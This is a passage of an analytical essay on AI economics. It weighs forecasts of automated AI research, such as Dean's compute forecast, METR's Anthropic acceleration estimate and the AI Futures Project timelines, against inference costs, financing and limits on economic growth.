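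This method is harder to apply to research than to Go, where every game has a clear winner. Models can learn from mathematics and programming problems in a similar way because a computer can check many of the answers, but it can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Ord warns that the method might stop improving language models after a few rounds, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. If it works, it lowers c, but it first uses chips that could have run agents or experiments.

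### A million researchers on 6% of the chips

Running automated researchers may take only a small share of an AI company's compute. In *Compute Forecast*, published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute, while experiments would take 35%. He kept the researchers' share low because he expected the company to have plenty of research labour and too little compute for experiments. He describes the split as a best guess.

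His detailed table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027: 600,000 copies, each generating 430 tokens a second. The company would spend $45 billion on compute in that quarter, so 6% is $2.7 billion. The copies would produce about 2,000 trillion tokens, at a cost of roughly $1.33 per million tokens, or $2 per hour for each copy.

The agents that ported Bun in May 2026 cost much more. Including the cost of everything they read, they cost $239 per million output tokens at posted prices, or about $35 at Anthropic's estimated cost of serving them. A laboratory running its own model pays roughly the lower figure, which is 26 times what Dean's forecast implies. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, they will fall by a factor of 11 to 32 in the 18 months between the port and late 2027. Agents like these could therefore reach the forecast price, but only if prices fall close to tenfold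 a year.

The forecast looks less plausible when we compare useful work instead of tokens. Dean treats 230 tokens a second as about 20 times human speed, so 430 tokens a second would be about 37 times human speed. At $2 an hour, an AI that fast would do an hour of human work for less than 6 cents. In METR's speedrun test, Claude Opus 4.8's inference cost very roughly $40 to $125 for each human hour. Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving costs would put the serving cost at $6 to $18, which is about 100 to 330 times the forecast cost. At the same rates of decline, prices would take two to three and a half years from July 2026 to fall that far. However, tokens are a poor measure of human thought, and a much better AI researcher might need fewer of them.

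Running a model faster also raises the cost of each token. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times as fast, but the chips produce about one-fifteenth as many tokens in total, so each token costs about 15 times as much.

Higher costs would undermine the forecast less than these gaps suggest, because Dean allocates 41% of compute to agents and experiments together, and agents get only about 15% of that. If σ is one and agents cost 26 times as much as he expected, research still runs at 62% of the speed it would otherwise have. If they cost 330 times as much, it runs at 43%. If agents and experiments are strong complements (σ = 0.5), the figures fall to 39% and 8%, because the laboratory has to move more chips away from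 experiments to keep enough agents running.

The company might also have more to spend than Dean assumed. His table has the leading company spending $30 billion on compute in 2026, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion.

His forecast for the speed of research is harder to defend. He expects AI to make algorithmic progress 2,000 times as fast by the end of 2027. If that means 2,000 times the pace of human researchers with the same chips, it is possible under Forethought's formula only when σ is above about 0.92. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ, 2.58, is high enough, but their alternative estimate, 0.89, would limit the speed-up to roughly 300-fold. If near-frontier experiments are as necessary as their second analysis suggests, even agents that cost nothing to run would speed up research very little.

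## Would automated AI research be enough for transformative AI?

The reply's third claim is that high prices hardly delay transformative AI once a laboratory has automated its research, because its agents will improve the next systems and make them cheap enough for other employers.

### How faster research would cut everyone's costs

Without automated research, an employer waits ln k / ln g years for an agent that starts at k times the affordable price and whose price falls g-fold each year. If automated research fits s years of price cuts into one, the wait becomes

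ln k / (s × ln g)

An employer who will pay $120 an hour has to wait 1.9 to 2.7 years for Ord's imagined $10,000-an-hour system. Doubling the pace would halve that wait, and a tenfold increase would cut it to two or three months.

AI prices were already falling quickly before anyone automated much research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Automated research would have to speed up that decline.

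In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025 on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. If prices also fell 1.7 times as fast, the employer's wait would shrink to between 1.1 and 1.6 years.

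That "if" matters because METR measured ability rather than price. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the result on trust.

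METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What the forecasters mean by automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most explicit account of how automated research would lead to wider change. Several of its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that Dean's compute forecast accompanied. *AI 2027* predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

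The group defines its milestones partly by what a leading AI company would give up. The company has an Automated Coder when it would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automated coders make it quicker to test ideas. Automated researchers also choose which ideas to test, and their discoveries produce the system that can do everyone else's office work.

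In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the extra speed AI gives engineers, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were that AI had made engineers at the laboratories twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder. On those figures, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a similar date of May 2028. If AI had made engineers only 1.2 times as fast by August, the date would move to May 2029.

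The argument is weakest where it moves from AI helping engineers to AI replacing them. Even if AI makes engineers much faster, there may be one essential task it can't do, and then a company that dismisses all its engineers can't finish its software.

METR's report changed the forecasts sharply. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

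They emphasise that for research to go 1.7 times as fast, researchers must become much more than 1.7 times as productive. In the simple research model with a fixed stock of chips, they would have to become about six times as productive if α is 0.3, or three times if it is 0.5. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

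The group also tried several simpler extrapolations. A straight line through recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's reported levels of automation gives late 2027, and using estimates of how much AI speeds up staff gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but they all rely heavily on a short run of data from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Amodei had called for one in September.

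Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines have become shorter, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents do much worse on real research inside OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his point about the level. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models. The trend is less discouraging. In March, agents completed 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long.

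OpenAI also asked its researchers a question close to the one that defines the Automated Coder. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. The definition requires a company to give up all its engineers permanently.

These researchers use agents despite the cost. At posted prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An engineer at METR's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents would have to do 16 hours of useful engineering a day to match the price of human work. However, OpenAI doesn't pay posted prices for its own models, and it hasn't said how many hours of human work the agents replaced.

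### Research against ordinary work

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (Epoch AI, 2025), is the strongest challenge to the third claim. They accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used only for that, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think it would create more value if people used it for ordinary work.

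Erdil and Barnett start from American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes around 0.2 percentage points of that to company-funded research. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings for each worker. Much of the rest came from better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

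If the other sources of productivity growth stayed the same, raising that growth to 10% a year would require research to contribute 8.5 percentage points, about 21 times as much as before.

That figure probably overstates how much research would have to contribute, because new technology also gives companies a reason to buy equipment. In the standard growth model, capital eventually grows in step with output, and the effect of research on growth is its productivity gain divided by labour's share of output. Erdil and Barnett put labour's elasticity of output at about 0.6, which can stand in for its share. Research would then have contributed 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points a year. That is 35% of the growth instead of 20%, and reaching 10% growth would take 13 times the previous contribution.

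Thirteenfold is still a lot for research as a whole. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes scenarios in which AI takes over the nonphysical parts of scientific work. In these scenarios, output rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only doubles in some other fields, presumably because scientists there need laboratories and materials. Doubling research everywhere would add only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

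Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is far more work to automate outside research.

These two ratios also imply that scarce AI workers would eventually add more to output in research than spread across the whole economy. Adding 1% to the whole workforce would raise output by about 0.6%. Putting the same number of workers into research would enlarge its staff by 20% and eventually raise output by about 2.2%, if we treat research as using only labour. Under these assumptions, the best division would put one worker in six into research, compared with about one in twenty now. Erdil and Barnett also consider a much higher estimate of the effect of research, half that of labour, which would raise the best share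 to one in three.

If agents are expensive and few, research is a good place to use the first of them, but once they are plentiful, most should work elsewhere. Companies don't assign agents for the good of the whole economy, however. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so companies have less reason to use agents for it. AI laboratories may be an exception because they can sell a better model themselves, at least until competitors catch up.

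Even if ordinary work produces most of AI's value, automated research could affect when that value arrives. If automated research produced a cheap, capable AI office worker two years sooner, nearly all the economic gains could come from the office worker, but they would arrive two years earlier because of the research.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about the order of automation bears more directly on the date. They think AI that can do all of a researcher's job will be able to do most other jobs too, and that companies will have automated many of those first. For example, they list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that AI could do only six with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies.

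This is a weak guide to AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. A laboratory doesn't need a licence to let an agent run an experiment, and its staff know the work well enough to build training tasks from it. Research can also succeed when many ideas fail, if a few are very good, unlike payroll work, where most salaries have to be correct. If the first agents are expensive, AI researchers' high pay is another reason to start with their work. But Erdil and Barnett are right that research takes more than reasoning. An agent also has to manage long projects and work with other people, and one that could do so would be useful in many offices.

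Since 2025, automation of research and of paid work has advanced together, with neither clearly coming first, because coding agents are both the laboratories' best-selling product and their main research tool. Erdil and Barnett also argued that earlier automation of programming had not dramatically accelerated research. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is now evidence against that, though it covers only one company and is far short of an explosion.

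Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could improve itself for long without more chips, because experiments would be limited. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project partly agree that the wider economy would have to help. Their model leaves out faster chip production, so Eli Lifland shortens its estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to later milestones, citing automated hardware research, hardware production and the economy in general. Brendan Halstead caps that time at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. Some of the fast forecasts by Lifland and colleagues in the August update therefore assume a form of the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett describe.

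### Where the money for research comes from

A laboratory's research budget comes from customers and investors. If AI costs too much for most employers, the laboratory sells less and has less to spend on chips, even if it is willing to pay a high price to run its own agents.

A cut in compute could slow research more than expensive agents do. In the simple research model, making agents ten times as expensive leaves a laboratory with about half of its output if α is 0.3, because it can still run its experiments. Cutting the laboratory's compute to a tenth leaves it with a tenth of its output.

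OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year. After two years at OpenAI's recent pace, a laboratory would have 16 times as much compute, compared with 1.7 times as much if its spending stayed flat.

So far, sales have shown no sign of such a stop. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. One possible explanation they offer is that coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025 and set off a single burst of sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023. The other is that each new level of ability brings in new customers, in which case rapid growth could continue as long as the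 models keep improving.

The cost objection makes the second possibility less likely if the next level of ability starts at a price few customers can pay. You and Bye already saw hints of a slowdown within 2026, but the figures are too rough for much confidence. Customers also need to gain enough from AI to keep buying it. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist at the investment company Apollo found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had stayed flat outside the seven largest technology companies. Margins could have stayed flat even if AI helped, because competition may have forced companies to pass their savings on to customers. But a large gain in productivity should eventually raise revenue per worker.

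Investors can cover a gap between sales and spending. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's sales surged.

Apollo's funds led the largest part, $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with similar support from Google.

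Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports ($24 billion) and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would have cost $660 million more a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter. Without Broadcom, though, lenders might have refused to lend so much at any reasonable rate.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but confidence can fade quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. Share prices fell steeply in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, but that doesn't necessarily stop lending backed by long contracts.

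A limit on the supply of chips is a few years further away. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's compute triples, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five.

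After that, fourfold growth would require companies to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would take it to $4 trillion, or almost 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

How much ordinary customers matter therefore depends on how soon automated research arrives. If it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the laboratories will probably have the money and chips they need. If it takes until the early 2030s, broad automation may have to come first, because only a much larger AI industry could pay for the research.

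### A researcher, a worker and a growing economy

People can agree on when AI will automate research and still disagree by decades on when it will transform the economy. The table compares forecasts with clear definitions. The last column covers the case where agents cost several times what most employers would pay a person.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast | Effect of high running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
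| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) | Small, because the company has its own chips and expensive engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best people | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | Moderate, because agents take chips from experiments |
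| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | None on the definition, large on how many people use it |
| Double-digit growth | GDP in advanced economies grows at least 10% a year | Extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years (Moll and Imas, September 2026) | Large, because growth requires wide use |

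A Top-Expert-Dominating AI that costs $10,000 an hour would meet its definition but replace hardly anyone. The number of copies also matters. Stewart reports an upper-bound estimate that the world could soon have nearly two billion agents if they all run on cheap models. If an expert agent needed 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only 20 million.

Physical work adds another delay. Anthropic researcher Tao Lin expects broadly superhuman AI by about the end of 2027, but he thinks people will lose their jobs in stages because companies must first build enough robots (People Matters, *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*).

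In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but still think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a more reasonable expectation. They are responding to much higher forecasts, including Amodei's 10% to 15% and Aschenbrenner's 30% or more.

Even free AI might not produce double-digit growth. Suppose, for example, that AI can do work that makes up 40% of the cost of everything people buy, and nothing can replace the other 60%. If AI does its part for free and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining work, output can rise by at most 1 / 0.6, or 67%. Over 15 years, that adds about 3.5% a year to ordinary growth. Over five years, it would add almost 11% a year, but the extra growth would then stop unless AI could do more of the remaining work.

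High running costs would slow the economic change, but automated research could speed it up by lowering those costs. Even after inference became cheap, retraining displaced workers and reorganising their employers would take time. The slower path could still count as transformative if the definition didn't require double-digit growth. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with 35 years at 2%.
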